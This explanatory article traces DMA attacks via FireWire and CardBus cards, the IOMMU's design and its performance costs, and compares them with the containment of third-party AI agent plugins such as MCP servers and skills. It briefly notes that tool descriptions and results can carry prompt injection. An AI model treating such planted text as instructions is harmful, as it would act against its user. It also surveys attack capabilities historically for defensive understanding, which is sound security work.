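# DMA attacks through expansion cards, the IOMMU, and the containment of untrusted AI agent plugins

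## How expansion cards reach memory and how AI agents load tools

A direct memory access (DMA) attack uses a device that can read and write a computer's main memory directly. Network cards, disk controllers and graphics processors routinely use DMA to move data in and out of memory without tying up the processor with copying. A malicious device can use the same access to collect passwords and encryption keys, or to overwrite part of the operating system and take over the machine. The usual defence is the input-output memory management unit (IOMMU), hardware between devices and memory that blocks each device from any address the operating system has not opened to it.

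AI agents have created a software problem that looks similar. An agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and other code carries them out. Since about 2023, users have been adding tools written by strangers to their agents, and many of these tools run with all of the user's own rights. A tool installed to fetch the weather can often read every file in the home directory, much as a card bought for its network socket could read every byte in a laptop's memory. How far the history of expansion cards helps with agent tools depends partly on which hardware or software controls the access that each card or tool has to data.

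### Pages and the memory management unit

Main memory is a long row of bytes, each with a number called its physical address. The operating system allocates memory in pages, usually of 4 KiB (4,096 bytes), so a laptop with 8 GiB of memory has about 2.1 million pages. Programs use virtual addresses, which a circuit in the processor called the memory management unit (MMU) translates into physical addresses. The MMU does this using tables that the kernel, the core of the operating system, has written for each program.

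Suppose a program reads virtual address 20,580. Counting from zero, that is byte 100 of virtual page 5. If the program's table pairs virtual page 5 with physical page 900, the MMU sends the read to physical address 3,686,500, which is byte 100 of page 900. A second program has its own table, so it can use the same virtual address at the same time and reach physical page 12,004. The first program has no address that leads to that page unless the kernel shares it. If a program tries to access a page for which its table has no entry, the MMU stops the instruction and passes control to the kernel, which normally ends the program.

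Each entry also carries permissions, so a program may be able to read a page but not write to it or execute code from it. *Thunderclap* (Markettos, Rothwell and colleagues, 2019), a study of malicious peripherals, describes how the processor switches to a different set of tables whenever it turns to another process (a running program) and keeps recent translations in a small cache because the full lookup is slow.

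The MMU protects only memory. To open a file or network connection, a program has to ask the kernel through a system call, and the kernel decides mainly based on the user account the program runs under. On a typical desktop, two programs started by the same person can therefore open largely the same files, however well the MMU separates their memory. This matters a great deal for agent tools but hardly at all for expansion cards.

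### One packet, from card to memory

The simplest way to get data from a device into memory is for the processor to fetch each piece and store it, which keeps the processor busy for the whole transfer. The original IBM PC had a separate chip for this work, a DMA controller with four channels that could reach only the first megabyte of memory. PCI, the expansion bus that later took over in desktop computers, has no central DMA controller. Instead, a PCI device requests the bus and, once the bus controller grants the request, issues its own reads and writes, which is called bus mastering.

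Receiving a network packet is an example of this arrangement. *Dynamic DMA mapping Guide*, by Miller, Henderson and Jelinek, explains the steps for people who write Linux device drivers. A driver is the operating system code, usually with full privileges, that communicates with one kind of device.

Before any packet arrives, the driver reserves a buffer in memory. The card can't use the driver's virtual address for this buffer because the card's accesses don't pass through the processor's address translation, so the driver asks the kernel for an address the card can use. This is the buffer's physical address on a simple machine, or, if an IOMMU is active, an I/O virtual address that the IOMMU translates into the physical one. The driver puts this address in a descriptor ring, a list in memory that the driver and card share. It also declares the direction of the transfer, which in this case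 is from device to memory.

When the packet arrives over the cable, the card takes the next address from the ring, becomes bus master and writes the packet to memory while the processor does other work. The card then raises an interrupt, a signal that makes the processor pause and run the driver. The driver ends the card's permission to use the buffer and passes the packet to the network software, which delivers it to the waiting program, such as a browser. The card keeps its access to the ring for as long as the driver runs. Miller and colleagues distinguish these long-lived areas from packet buffers, where a driver should give the card access for one transfer and withdraw it right afterwards.

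The same driver code also works on machines that have no IOMMU. On those machines, ending the card's permission is only bookkeeping, and nothing enforces it. Nothing in the sequence forces the card to use the address it found in the ring, either. The card generates addresses itself, often under the control of a small processor running its own software, and if it put a different address on the bus, it would reach whatever was stored there, including the kernel's data.

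For this reason, Markettos and colleagues count a device with unrestricted DMA as part of the operating system's trusted computing base, the hardware and software that must behave correctly for a security guarantee to hold. Without an IOMMU, people who encrypt their disks are trusting the software inside the network card as well as the encryption software and the kernel, though they tend to think only of the last two. As a defence, the IOMMU is meant to let the operating system treat the card as untrusted.

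### CardBus, ExpressCard and USB

For a long time, adding a device that could do DMA usually meant opening the computer's case. Laptop slots changed that by letting users insert a card from outside while the machine was running. The PC Card of 1990, about the size of a credit card, began as a way to add memory and used a slow 16-bit bus. CardBus, which followed in 1995 and reached laptops from late 1997, is in effect PCI in the same package, including bus mastering. It moves four bytes at a time, 33 million times a second, for a peak of 132 megabytes a second.

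ExpressCard replaced it from 2003. The slot offers one lane of PCI Express (PCI's faster successor) and one USB port, and a card can be designed to use either. ExpressCard never became as popular as the PC Card, because by then USB could do most of what people wanted from a slot, and by 2011 many laptops had no expansion slot at all. People still wanted fast external devices, and Thunderbolt, which carries PCI Express over a cable, took over that role. Thunderbolt devices can also master the bus.

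Markettos and colleagues divide device connections into those that pass messages and those that share memory, and they put native USB in the first group. To read a file from a USB stick, the operating system sends a request and the stick sends back data, without specifying a memory address. The USB host controller, a chip on the computer's side that does have DMA, stores the data at an address that its own driver chose. To read memory, a malicious stick would first have to exploit a flaw in the host controller, which Markettos and colleagues thought might be feasible but did not explore. USB devices carry other risks, such as a stick that poses as a keyboard and types commands, but those attacks use the operating system's normal input channels rather than direct access to memory.

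The shape of a connector does not reliably show which principle applies. An ExpressCard that uses the slot's USB contacts has the same access as a USB memory stick, while one that uses the PCI Express contacts can master the bus, and the owner may have no way to tell them apart. USB-C creates the same problem on current machines. The socket carries USB by default, but a device can negotiate a switch to Thunderbolt, which also carries PCI Express. People who plug in a charger or a projector may not realise how much access they are granting.

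### One request, from model to tool and back

A large language model takes in text and produces text, so it cannot look up today's weather or open a file by itself. *Securing AI Agent Execution* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) describes how agents use tools to do such things. The model writes a structured request, known as a tool call. Ordinary software interprets the request and runs the matching tool, and the result goes back into the model's context, the text that the model reads before it writes anything further.

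Early agents needed separate glue code for each tool. In 2024 the AI company Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for tools, which has since become the standard way to connect them. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) describes a host application, such as a chat program or code editor, that runs one or more clients, which connect to servers. An MCP server is any program that offers tools through the protocol, and it often runs on the user's own laptop. Bühler and colleagues found more than 6,000 servers in a single public directory in 2025. When the maintainers announced the current version in July 2026, they reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of the main development kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). These kits are libraries for programmers, so their downloads are a poor measure of how many people use servers.

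The weather lookup used as an example in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) can illustrate a request from start to finish. If the weather server is local, the client first launches it as a subprocess. The client and server then exchange single lines of text over standard input and output, as Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026) specifies.

The client requests a list of tools from the server. The server returns an entry with a name, "get_weather", a sentence of description and a schema that requires one piece of text, the location. The client passes this entry to the model. Suppose the user asks whether to take a coat in New York. Based on the description, the model writes a call to "get_weather" with "New York" as the location. The client can show the call to the user, refuse it or forward it. If the client forwards it, the server's code runs and returns a line of text giving the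 weather as 72°F and partly cloudy. The client adds that line to the context, and the model writes a reply advising the user to leave the coat at home.

Most tasks need several rounds. Bühler and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes documentation for a codebase, using one server to read and write files and another to fetch web pages. The agent keeps sending results to the model and making the calls it requests until the model gives its final answer or the agent stops the loop, for instance after a timeout or too many calls.

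By the end of such an exchange, the tool's author has supplied both text and code. The text includes the tool's description and its result, which both enter the model's context. The model may treat a sentence in either as an instruction, which is the weakness behind prompt injection. The code has run on the user's machine. The main safeguard in the Model Context Protocol applies to tool calls. The protocol recommends that a human always be able to deny a call and that clients show the user the inputs before sending them, but an application can omit both measures. Even if a client follows these recommendations, a local server is already running when the first call comes up for approval, because the client had to launch it to learn which tools the server offers.

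A skill is a lighter kind of add-on. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* describes it, at its simplest, as a directory with a file called SKILL.md that begins with a name and a description. One of Anthropic's skills lets its model Claude fill out PDF forms, which it could previously explain but hardly do. When the agent starts, it loads only the names and descriptions of the installed skills. According to Agent Skills, the site of what is now an open standard, the agent loads the full instructions when a task calls for them, and may then run code from the same directory. A skill needs no server because its text goes straight to the model as guidance and its scripts run through whatever ability the agent already has to execute commands. "Plugin" is a convenient word for both MCP servers and skills.

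### What stands between a plugin and the machine

A local MCP server and a script from a skill are both ordinary processes. Their instructions run on the processor, so the MMU checks every memory address they use, and the kernel checks every request for a file or a connection. Such plugins cannot simply overwrite the kernel the way a bus-mastering card could on a machine without an IOMMU.

A local server can use the privileges it starts with. Bühler and colleagues point out that many local servers run without isolation and inherit the operating system privileges of the agent that launched them. The Model Context Protocol project's security guidance likewise advises clients to warn users that servers run with the client's privileges. These are usually the user's privileges, which include access to documents, saved credentials and the network. A remote server runs its code on someone else's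 processor and returns only text, though that text can still mislead the model.

The IOMMU checks addresses that devices put on the bus, and an ordinary plugin puts none there, so the IOMMU has no part in any of this. Even when a plugin reads a file and the disk controller moves the data into memory by DMA, the kernel and the controller's driver supply the address. The IOMMU checks whether the controller may write to that page. The result is the same whether the request came from a word processor or from a plugin copying the user's private keys, so even the strictest IOMMU settings don't stop the plugin.

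The one exception arises when a plugin gets control of a device. Graphics processors (GPUs) perform DMA, and Markettos and colleagues recount that engineers originally designed the IOMMU to dedicate devices to virtual machines, which are complete computers simulated in software. If an operator runs a plugin in a virtual machine and gives that machine a whole GPU, code in the virtual machine can tell the GPU which addresses to read and write. Those accesses bypass the processor's MMU but go through the IOMMU, which keeps the GPU within that virtual machine's memory. This is an inference from the hardware's design, not the result of an experiment with agent plugins. A plugin that only uses the host's normal driver to run a computation on the GPU is a milder case, since the driver still controls which memory the GPU may use for the plugin.

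For all other plugins, the IOMMU is an inexact precedent. Engineers used it to put a checkpoint in front of a component that everybody had trusted by default. A CardBus card in a 2005 laptop typically reached memory without passing any checkpoint, so the remedy required new hardware. A plugin already passes through the MMU and the kernel at every step. The problem is that the kernel applies rules written for the user, which the plugin inherits.

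## 2004 to 2010: cards and cables that could read a laptop's whole memory

DMA attacks on ordinary laptops first drew wide attention in 2004, and they came through a FireWire cable rather than an expansion card. FireWire (also called IEEE 1394, or i.LINK by Sony) was a fast connection for camcorders, external disks and the first iPods. From late 2000 every new Mac had a FireWire port, as did many of the better PCs. Unlike USB, FireWire let an external device read and write the computer's memory directly.

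### An iPod that could read memory

On 26 October 2004, *Firewire/IEEE 1394 Considered Harmful to Physical Security* (Ruiu, 2004) announced "Owned by an iPod", a talk that Maximillian Dornseif of RWTH Aachen University would give two weeks later at the PacSec conference in Tokyo. An attacker only had to plug a prepared device into the FireWire port of a running computer. Operators of public terminals often blocked the reset and power switches so that visitors could not restart the machine and tamper with it. Ruiu warned them that this was not enough, because the new techniques needed no restart. Ruiu expected the techniques to work in some cases even if the operating system did not support FireWire, as long as the port had power.

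Ruiu wrote the advisory before the talk, so it describes only what Dornseif planned. According to a later version in Gentoo's mailing-list archive, Dornseif did demonstrate the techniques. Accounts differ on the target. Seltzer's *Firewire The Skeleton Keyhole into Your System* (2008) names a Mac, while Cert-IST's *Vulnerability in the Firewire protocol* (2008) mentions a Linux system.

Mac programmers already knew the principle. Rentzsch (2004) remarked in *Securing FireWire* that the security community had taken a couple of years to draw more attention to the problem, and that the iPod had made it news.

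Dornseif returned to the subject with two colleagues in *FireWire all your memory are belong to us* (Becher, Dornseif and Klein, 2005), which set out what an attacker could do by reading or writing memory. Reading reveals the contents of the screen, any text in memory and possibly encryption keys. Writing allows the attacker to insert code into a running program or change which user account the program belongs to, which can give an ordinary program an administrator's privileges.

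They also listed which systems they could attack. They could read and write memory on FreeBSD, but only write to it on Linux. Windows 2000 crashed, and neither reading nor writing worked on Windows XP. Both had worked on Mac OS until version 10.3.9 blocked them. The slides don't explain the failures, so Windows XP could have been safe, or nobody had yet found a working attack.

The talk also described a forensic use for this access. Investigators who seize a running computer lose the record of running programs and open connections if they cut the power, but they contaminate the evidence if they run tools on the machine. A device that copies memory without help from the machine's software avoids both problems, so Becher and colleagues suggested keeping FireWire ports available on computers likely to be involved in an incident, provided that the owner physically secured them.

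### Expansion buses and peripheral buses

The security consultant Adam Boileau (2006) ran the attack live on a volunteer's Windows XP laptop during *Hit by a Bus*, a talk at the Ruxcon conference, and reported that it worked. Windows gave direct memory access only to certain kinds of device, but it relied on each device's description of itself. Seltzer later explained that Boileau's Linux computer posed as an iPod, so Windows gave it access. According to Cert-IST, an attacker could use this to get past the login on a locked session or open a command prompt with administrator's rights.

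Boileau's copying tool read 50 MiB in a little over 16 seconds. At that speed, copying a laptop's entire 1 GiB of memory would take between five and six minutes. The slides also list a planned demonstration of recovering passwords typed during startup, potentially including the passphrase for an encrypted disk. Boileau labelled other uses, such as recording keystrokes and hiding malicious software in the system, as speculation.

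An attacker on the bus sees physical pages, which move around as programs run, without the virtual addresses that keep each program's data in order. This made searches slow, and the tools were immature, which Cert-IST thought were reasons not to be alarmed. That was fair for memory reconstruction in general, but less reassuring for someone with a locked laptop, because Boileau's attack had to find only one piece of Windows.

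Boileau distinguished peripheral buses from expansion buses to explain why FireWire allowed all this and USB did not. Serial ports, parallel ports, keyboard sockets and USB are peripheral buses, where the device and the computer have a client-server relationship and the device can do only what the protocol defines. ISA, PCI, CardBus and FireWire are expansion buses, where devices are peers that can master the bus and reach memory directly. Boileau described what these devices can do as "limited only by the creativity of the device engineer". FireWire's classification as an expansion bus surprised people because it seems like USB to someone plugging in a camera.

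The distinction closely matches the one Markettos and colleagues draw between message passing and shared memory. Watson, one of those colleagues, was still teaching a version of it at Cambridge in October 2025.

A laptop without a FireWire port was not necessarily safe. Frantzen (2008) noted in *Firewire in the limelight* that an attacker could insert a FireWire adapter into a PC Card slot and wait for the operating system to install the drivers and activate it. The slot was itself an expansion bus, so an attacker with the right card did not need FireWire.

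### When the card itself is the attacker

David Hulton had raised that possibility at the ShmooCon conference in early 2006, some months before Boileau's talk. Hulton worked for Pico Computing, which was developing CardBus cards with an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the owner can reprogram. A programmer can design such a card to issue any memory request.

According to the ShmooCon programme, Hulton planned to cover several attacks in his 2006 talk, *Cardbus Bus-Mastering*, including finding passwords and secret keys in memory, unlocking screensavers, changing what running programs do, taking over other devices on the PCI bus, and planting malicious software in memory or in a device's firmware. The programme also advertised demonstrations, code and an open-source CardBus controller, and listed possible defensive uses such as virus detection and forensics.

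The demonstrations probably never happened. Hackaday's *Shmoocon 2006*, a news report on the talk, repeats most of the claims but adds that Hulton had no demo. The programme promised the demonstrations before the talk took place, so the news report is better evidence. Later mentions of an attack are weak evidence against it. *Compromission physique par le bus PCI* (Devine and Vissian, 2009) states that Hulton reportedly presented an example of an attack with a PC Card, but its source was Boileau's slides, where Boileau had written "apparently" and noted that no link could be found. SC Media's *Black Hat Wireless Vulnerabilities* also noted that nobody had posted the presentation or a video. Hulton's list is therefore best read as plausible predictions.

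Devine and Vissian, two engineers at Thales, supplied the missing demonstration of the central prediction. They bought a PCI card and a CardBus card with FPGAs and built a proof of concept against Windows XP. Their code ran inside the Windows logon process, which has the system's highest privileges, and displayed a message box. They called this version unremarkable and planned a more capable one, along with versions for newer Windows releases and Linux. Like a FireWire attack, theirs required physical access, but the attacker also had to design hardware. One of their cards stopped some recent computers from starting until they reprogrammed it. They had to program the other on an old ThinkPad because the card's software failed on dual-core laptops.

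In *Subverting Windows 7 x64 Kernel with DMA Attacks*, Devine and Aumaitre (2010) used a PCMCIA card (another name for a PC Card) whose FPGA contained a small processor. They announced that they would show how to bypass two protections in 64-bit Windows 7, code signing and PatchGuard, by changing the operating system's internal structures in memory. Code signing blocks kernel code without an approved signature from loading, and PatchGuard checks whether anything has altered the kernel.

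This description comes from a conference abstract, a source much like the programme for Hulton's talk. It deserves more confidence because Devine already had a working card, and because Markettos and colleagues list this talk among the attacks that extended the FireWire technique to other buses. If the attack worked as described, it mattered because a card that wrote to memory from outside could undo Microsoft's years of work hardening the kernel against malicious software.

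### Switching off the port

All the early defences meant giving something up. Ruiu suggested disconnecting the wires behind the external FireWire sockets on public machines, and filling the sockets on laptops with epoxy if the owner could do without them. He also suggested that employers warn staff not to plug unknown FireWire devices into computers holding sensitive information.

Users could take less drastic measures in software, such as turning the port off in the computer's startup settings or stopping the operating system from loading the FireWire driver. On Linux they could keep the driver but refuse direct memory access, and on some Macs they could set a firmware password. Boileau warned that security products that banned particular devices, such as iPods, would generally not work, because a device that could pose as an iPod to gain access could also pose as something else.

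Seltzer accepted that disabling the port was effective but doubted that people would keep it disabled. Anyone who occasionally copied video from a camcorder would have to enable the port each time and remember to disable it afterwards. In *Unlocking Windows Using FireWire*, written for the security company F-Secure, Jarno (2008) recommended disabling the port only to people who didn't use it.

For machines without an IOMMU, Devine and Vissian recommended disabling CardBus as well as FireWire, which also ruled out any network card that used the slot. They proposed an alternative for 64-bit Linux machines with more than 4 GB of memory. PCI requests of the kind they studied used 32-bit addresses and could reach only the first 4 GB. The kernel could reserve that region for device transfers and keep programs and their data above it. This would have blocked the attack without disabling the slot,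 but it would have left programs with 4 GB less memory.

### Why vendors trusted devices

Slashdot's *Aging Security Vulnerability Still Allows PC Takeover* (2008) quotes Boileau's reason for holding back the attack tool in 2006: Microsoft had been "a little cagey" about whether FireWire memory access was a real security issue. Boileau released the tool in March 2008, soon after researchers had shown how to recover disk encryption keys from chilled memory chips, which had already interested the press in attacks on physical machines.

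Microsoft's Bill Sisk told Seltzer that this was "a hardware design industry issue that affects multiple operating systems", not a software vulnerability. He added that Windows could restrict a device's access in some cases, though this would reduce speed and add complexity, and that setting an upper limit on the addresses the device could use would not give enough protection.

Sisk's argument was only partly right for FireWire. The standard for FireWire controllers provided a filter that let software decide, for each device, whether requests went straight to memory. Becher and colleagues showed that the Linux driver opened this filter to every device, and that its programmers had left a note saying they still had to add a way to manage it. Apple's driver could shut off direct access completely. An operating system could therefore have done more without new hardware, though a device that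 it filtered out would lose the speed advantage of direct access.

The argument was much stronger for cards. In the x86 computers that Devine and Vissian studied, the memory controller did not translate or filter requests from the PCI bus. They attributed this to performance. A better Windows driver for the card would not have helped, because a malicious card could ignore its driver.

The same design was also supported by habits formed when DMA devices sat inside the case. Markettos and colleagues describe thousands of drivers written around "historic mutual trust" between the kernel and the device. Removing that trust would have meant revisiting all those drivers as well as the hardware.

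Vendors also argued that someone with unlimited physical access to a computer could attack it in many other ways. Microsoft gave the example of installing another operating system. Boileau agreed, calling physical access to a general-purpose computer "game over". This argument is weaker for a locked laptop with an encrypted disk. A thief who removes the disk or starts another operating system gets only encrypted data, whereas a DMA device can search the running machine's memory for the key. The attack can also be quick and discreet. Boileau observed that nobody in an internet café would look twice at a customer plugging in an iPod. Seltzer was right, however, that the danger remained far smaller than that of remote attacks, because the attacker had to reach the computer while it was switched on.

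Markettos and colleagues trace concern about DMA attacks back to machines of the 1960s, citing a doctoral thesis from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *An Input/Output Architecture for Virtual Memory Computer Systems* (Clark, 1973). Clark observed that many large systems did not let users run input and output directly. The system carried out each operation for them, partly to enforce protection, which added overhead and limited users to the methods built into the system. The worry seems to have been that users might misdirect a trustworthy device, rather than that the device itself might be malicious, but in both cases something has to check where a transfer goes in memory.

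By 2009 some PCs had an IOMMU, which could make this check, and Devine and Vissian listed it first among their countermeasures. Linux already supported it, but several distributions, including Debian, left it off for fear of compatibility problems. Windows 7, the target of the 2010 attack, did not use the IOMMU, according to Markettos and colleagues.

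## 2006 to 2016: the IOMMU and how it limits what a device can reach

Engineers invented the IOMMU to get around limits on the addresses devices could use, not to stop malicious cards. *The Price of Safety* (Ben-Yehuda, Xenidis and colleagues, 2007) traces it to the arrival of 64-bit processors, when most devices could still produce only 32-bit addresses and so could reach only the first 4 GB of memory. The IOMMU translated those addresses, so the kernel could put a buffer anywhere in memory and give the device a low address for it. It could also make scattered pages look like one continuous block to a device, as Psistakis (2017) explains in *IOMMU Support for Virtual-Address Remote DMA in an ARMv8 environment*.

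With virtual machines, the IOMMU is also used to keep a device assigned to one machine out of the memory of the others. IBM, Intel and AMD were adapting their IOMMUs for this by 2006 (Ben-Yehuda, Mason and colleagues, *Utilizing IOMMUs for Virtualization in Linux and Xen*, 2006). Intel's version is called VT-d (Virtualization Technology for Directed I/O), AMD's is AMD-Vi, and Arm's is the System MMU (SMMU). Markettos and colleagues describe the three as broadly similar, so an account of Intel's design largely fits the others.

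### From a device's request to a physical address

When a packet comes in from the network, the card sends a write request over PCI Express. The request contains the data, an I/O virtual address and, in its header, an identifier for the card. *Active Access* (Besta and Hoefler, 2019) describes the path of such a request through Intel's IOMMU.

The IOMMU first uses the identifier to find the card's page table. Two lookup tables in main memory record which page table belongs to which device, and a small cache holds the results of recent lookups. PCI Express identifiers have 16 bits, so a machine could in principle have 65,536 separate page tables, though Markettos and colleagues note that it may have only a few dozen devices.

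Next, the IOMMU looks for the requested page in the IOTLB, its cache of recent translations. If the translation isn't there, the IOMMU walks the card's page table. With 48-bit addresses, this takes four reads from main memory. Each read narrows the search to a smaller region, and the last one returns an entry containing the physical page number.

That entry also has one permission bit for reading and one for writing. If the write bit is on, the card's data goes to the physical page. If the bit is off, or the table has no entry for the page, the IOMMU discards the data. A forbidden read returns no data to the card. When it blocks a read or a write, the IOMMU tries to record the address in a fault log and interrupts the processor so that the operating system can respond. The log has a fixed size, so if the operating system reads it too slowly, some blocked attempts go unrecorded.

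The operating system decides which devices share a page table. Devices with the same table form a protection domain, and each can reach all the memory that the table maps for any of them. A system with a single domain still keeps a malicious card away from most of memory, but the card can read or change buffers meant for the disk controller. Giving each device its own domain prevents this.

All of this depends on the identifier being genuine. *True IOMMU Protection from DMA Attacks* (Markuze, Morrison and Tsafrir, 2016) assumes that it is, and says this holds on machines that use only PCI Express. The assumption can fail if several devices sit behind one bridge to the older PCI bus, because the IOMMU may be unable to tell them apart. CardBus is in effect PCI, so this exception could apply to the cards that had caused concern.

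### The life of a mapping

A mapping for a network packet normally lasts for one transfer. When the driver asks for an address the card can use, the kernel chooses a free range of I/O virtual addresses, writes the entries into the card's page table with the permissions the driver requested, and returns the first address.

After the transfer, the driver calls the kernel to unmap the buffer, and the kernel deletes the entries. The card may still have access, because the IOTLB may hold a copy of the translation. To remove that copy, the kernel puts a command in a queue that the IOMMU reads. The old address is guaranteed to stop working only once the IOMMU has finished. To detect this, the kernel can also instruct the IOMMU to write to a particular memory location when it finishes, and check that location until the value changes.

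Descriptor rings, which stay mapped while the driver runs, occupy pages that hold nothing else. The card can change a ring at any time, so the driver has to treat its contents as untrusted.

### A 1,500-byte packet in a 4,096-byte page

Suppose the driver needs a buffer for a packet of up to 1,500 bytes, the usual maximum on Ethernet. The kernel puts the buffer in physical page 2,500, starting 1,024 bytes into the page. It then maps I/O virtual page 7 to that physical page with write-only access. The driver gives the card the address 29,696, which is byte 1,024 of page 7.

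The card writes to address 29,696. The IOMMU finds the entry for page 7, checks that the card may write there, and sends the data to physical address 10,241,024, which is byte 1,024 of page 2,500. If the card tried address 32,768 instead, the first byte of page 8, the IOMMU would find no entry and block the write.

But the card could also write to address 29,000, which is also in page 7, 328 bytes after the page starts and well before the buffer. The IOMMU allows the write because it checks page numbers and has no record of where in the page the buffer begins or ends. The buffer takes up 1,500 of the page's 4,096 bytes, so the card can also reach the other 2,596. If the buffer crossed into a second page, the card could reach 6,692 other bytes.

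The contents of those bytes are largely a matter of chance. Markuze and colleagues point out that the kernel's standard allocator puts unrelated items on the same page to save space, so a packet could share its page with sensitive kernel data. The permission bits limit the harm a little. A mapping for an incoming packet lets the card corrupt the neighbouring data but not read it, while a mapping for an outgoing packet lets the card read that data but not change it.

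One remedy is to give every buffer its own page. Markuze and colleagues thought this impractical for Linux, because code outside the drivers also allocates memory that ends up in transfers, and programmers would have to examine every such allocation. It would also waste memory, since a 1,500-byte packet would take up 4,096 bytes. *CAPIO* (2025) still describes IOMMU or MMU protection as working on whole pages, typically 4 KB, and proposes a different kind of hardware check for smaller regions.

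### When the kernel delays clearing the cache

Clearing the IOTLB is slow, and a busy network card may need it more than a million times a second. *Efficient Intra-Operating System Protection Against Harmful DMAs* (Malka, Amit and Tsafrir, 2015) distinguishes strict protection, in which the kernel unmaps each buffer immediately after its transfer, from deferred protection, which is faster but less safe. Under deferred protection, the kernel deletes the table entry at once but clears the IOTLB later, for many mappings together. Linux did this by default in 2016, waiting until 250 mappings had built up or 10 milliseconds had passed.

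In the example, the driver unmaps the buffer and the kernel deletes the entry for page 7. The firewall inspects the packet and approves it. If the IOTLB still holds the translation, the card can write to address 29,696 again and replace the approved packet with a harmful one. The kernel may have reused the memory by then, in which case the card overwrites the new data. An old mapping for an outgoing packet could let the card read that data.

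Markuze and colleagues say a 40-gigabit card can deliver 1.7 million packets of this size a second. At that rate 250 mappings build up in about 0.15 milliseconds, so the full 10 milliseconds applies only when traffic is light. Even 0.15 milliseconds may be long enough for an attack. A bug in their prototype overwrote buffers after the driver had unmapped them, much as a malicious card would, and they found that an overwrite within 10 microseconds could crash Linux. They did not try to turn this into a working attack.

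### The cost of immediate clearing

In 2007, Ben-Yehuda and colleagues published measurements of two IOMMUs from IBM-designed machines. On Linux without virtual machines, turning the IOMMU on made practically no difference to network throughput, but it increased processor use, usually by about 30% and at worst by 60%.

Those figures already included delayed clearing. Calgary, one of the two units, could not remove translations from its cache individually. To remove one, the kernel had to stop all DMA in the machine, wait for current transfers to finish and empty the whole cache. Doing this after every transfer "brought the system to its knees", so the programmers emptied the cache only when the kernel had worked through its supply of I/O virtual addresses and was about to reuse them. They acknowledged that this left a gap but said nobody had seen it cause trouble in practice. That was reasonable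 reassurance about faulty drivers, which go wrong by accident, but much less so about a malicious card designed to exploit the gap.

Because throughput held up, Ben-Yehuda and colleagues blamed the software more than the hardware, particularly the work of creating and removing mappings. Malka and colleagues also found in 2015 that slow hardware was only part of the problem in Linux.

By then networks were much faster, and servers had more processor cores competing to use the IOMMU. One clearing operation could take about 2,000 processor cycles on an Intel chip of the time, and a lock allowed only one core at a time to issue clearing commands. Markuze and colleagues measured the effect on a 16-core server receiving packets over a 40-gigabit link. Each packet spent about 70 microseconds waiting for the lock and under 3 microseconds on the clearing itself. Throughput with immediate clearing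 was a fifth of what the other configurations achieved, an 80% loss that Markettos and colleagues later cited as an obstacle to better protection.

That loss is close to a worst case. When the same server sent data in large blocks, it eventually reached the full 40 gigabits even with immediate clearing, because the card needed far fewer mappings. Response times for single messages barely changed in any configuration. An ordinary laptop makes far fewer transfers than this server did, so its owner would probably have noticed little slowdown from immediate clearing. Operating systems nevertheless delayed clearing by default on both.

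In *Utilizing the IOMMU Scalably* (2015), Peleg, Morrison and colleagues worked on making the IOMMU usable on many cores. One of their remedies gave each core its own list of mappings waiting to be cleared. This reduced competition for the lock but left old mappings usable for longer.

### Copying packets instead of withdrawing access

Markuze and colleagues proposed leaving the mappings in place and copying the data. Their kernel keeps a pool of permanently mapped buffers, called shadow buffers, for each device. When a driver wants to send a packet, the kernel copies it into a shadow buffer and gives the card that buffer's address. When a packet arrives, the card writes it to a shadow buffer and the kernel copies it out. The card never has access to the driver's original buffer, so the kernel normally doesn't have to unmap anything or clear a cache.

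This also solves the problem of neighbouring data. A page in the pool contains only shadow buffers for the same card with the same permissions, so the other 2,596 bytes in the example would hold only that card's traffic. Changing a packet after inspection would no longer work either, because the firewall would inspect the copy.

In these tests, copying a 1,500-byte packet was about 5.5 times faster than clearing the IOTLB, taking 0.11 microseconds instead of 0.61. Programmers usually try to avoid copying because DMA exists partly to spare the processor that work. The table compares the configurations for receiving large messages. The one-core figures for delayed and immediate clearing are calculated from ratios that Markuze and colleagues reported.

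| Configuration | Protects other data on the page | Protects memory once the transfer ends | Throughput, 1 core | Throughput, 16 cores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOMMU off | No | No | 100% | 100% |
| Delayed clearing | No | Not immediately | About 69% | About 100% |
| Immediate clearing | No | Yes | About 38% | About 20% |
| Copying | Yes | Yes | 76% | About 100% |

On 16 cores, copying used up to 60% more processor time than running with the IOMMU off, while delayed clearing used up to 20% more. Copying did worst when a single core sent data in 64 KB blocks. Each copy took 4.65 microseconds and pushed everything else out of the core's fastest cache, and throughput fell 10 to 20% below the other configurations. In a more realistic test with memcached, a program that many websites use to keep data in memory, copying reduced throughput by less than 2% compared with no protection and handled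 6.6 times as many requests as immediate clearing.

For very large buffers, Markuze and colleagues suggested copying only the partly filled pages at either end and mapping the full pages between them in the usual way. Their prototype, about 1,000 lines added to Linux, did not include this.

The design also lets a card read whatever remains in its shadow buffers from earlier transfers. Markuze and colleagues did not count this as a flaw, because they assumed the card had been hostile from the start and the system would never have trusted it with secrets. That assumption suits a card that a stranger plugs in, but it is less convincing if an attacker takes over the software on a laptop's own network card, because the buffers might still hold some of the owner's earlier traffic.

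Markettos and colleagues accepted that copying protected against the known attacks but thought it too slow to be a complete solution. They recorded which addresses different devices used and found that graphics processors accessed far more memory than network cards did, so a method designed for packets might not suit them. In *DAMN* (Markuze, Smolyar and colleagues, 2018), some of the researchers who had proposed copying tried to avoid the extra copy by placing packets from the start in memory that the card could always reach. Markettos and colleagues noted that the kernel still had to copy incoming packets out of that memory.

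### Faster networks and a cheaper form of strict protection

At higher speeds, the IOMMU can slow networking even when clearing is delayed. *Overcoming the IOTLB wall for multi-100-Gbps Linux-based networking* tested a 200-gigabit link with Linux's default settings and found that turning on the IOMMU could reduce throughput by up to 20%, although the processor had capacity to spare. The cause was the IOTLB's small size. Earlier researchers had estimated that the cache on some Intel processors holds only 64 translations and that each miss takes about 330 nanoseconds. On a 200-gigabit link, a full-sized packet arrives every 60 nanoseconds.

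Mapping memory in 2 MiB pages instead of 4 KiB pages recovered the lost throughput, because sixty-four translations then cover 128 MiB instead of 256 KiB. But each mapping gives the card access to 512 times as much memory, which is safe only if the kernel puts nothing else in those large pages.

In *Fast & Safe IO Memory Protection*, Rubin, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) kept immediate clearing but nearly eliminated its overhead, with small changes to the operating system and none to the hardware. They accepted that strict protection makes cache misses unavoidable and worked to reduce the overhead of each miss.

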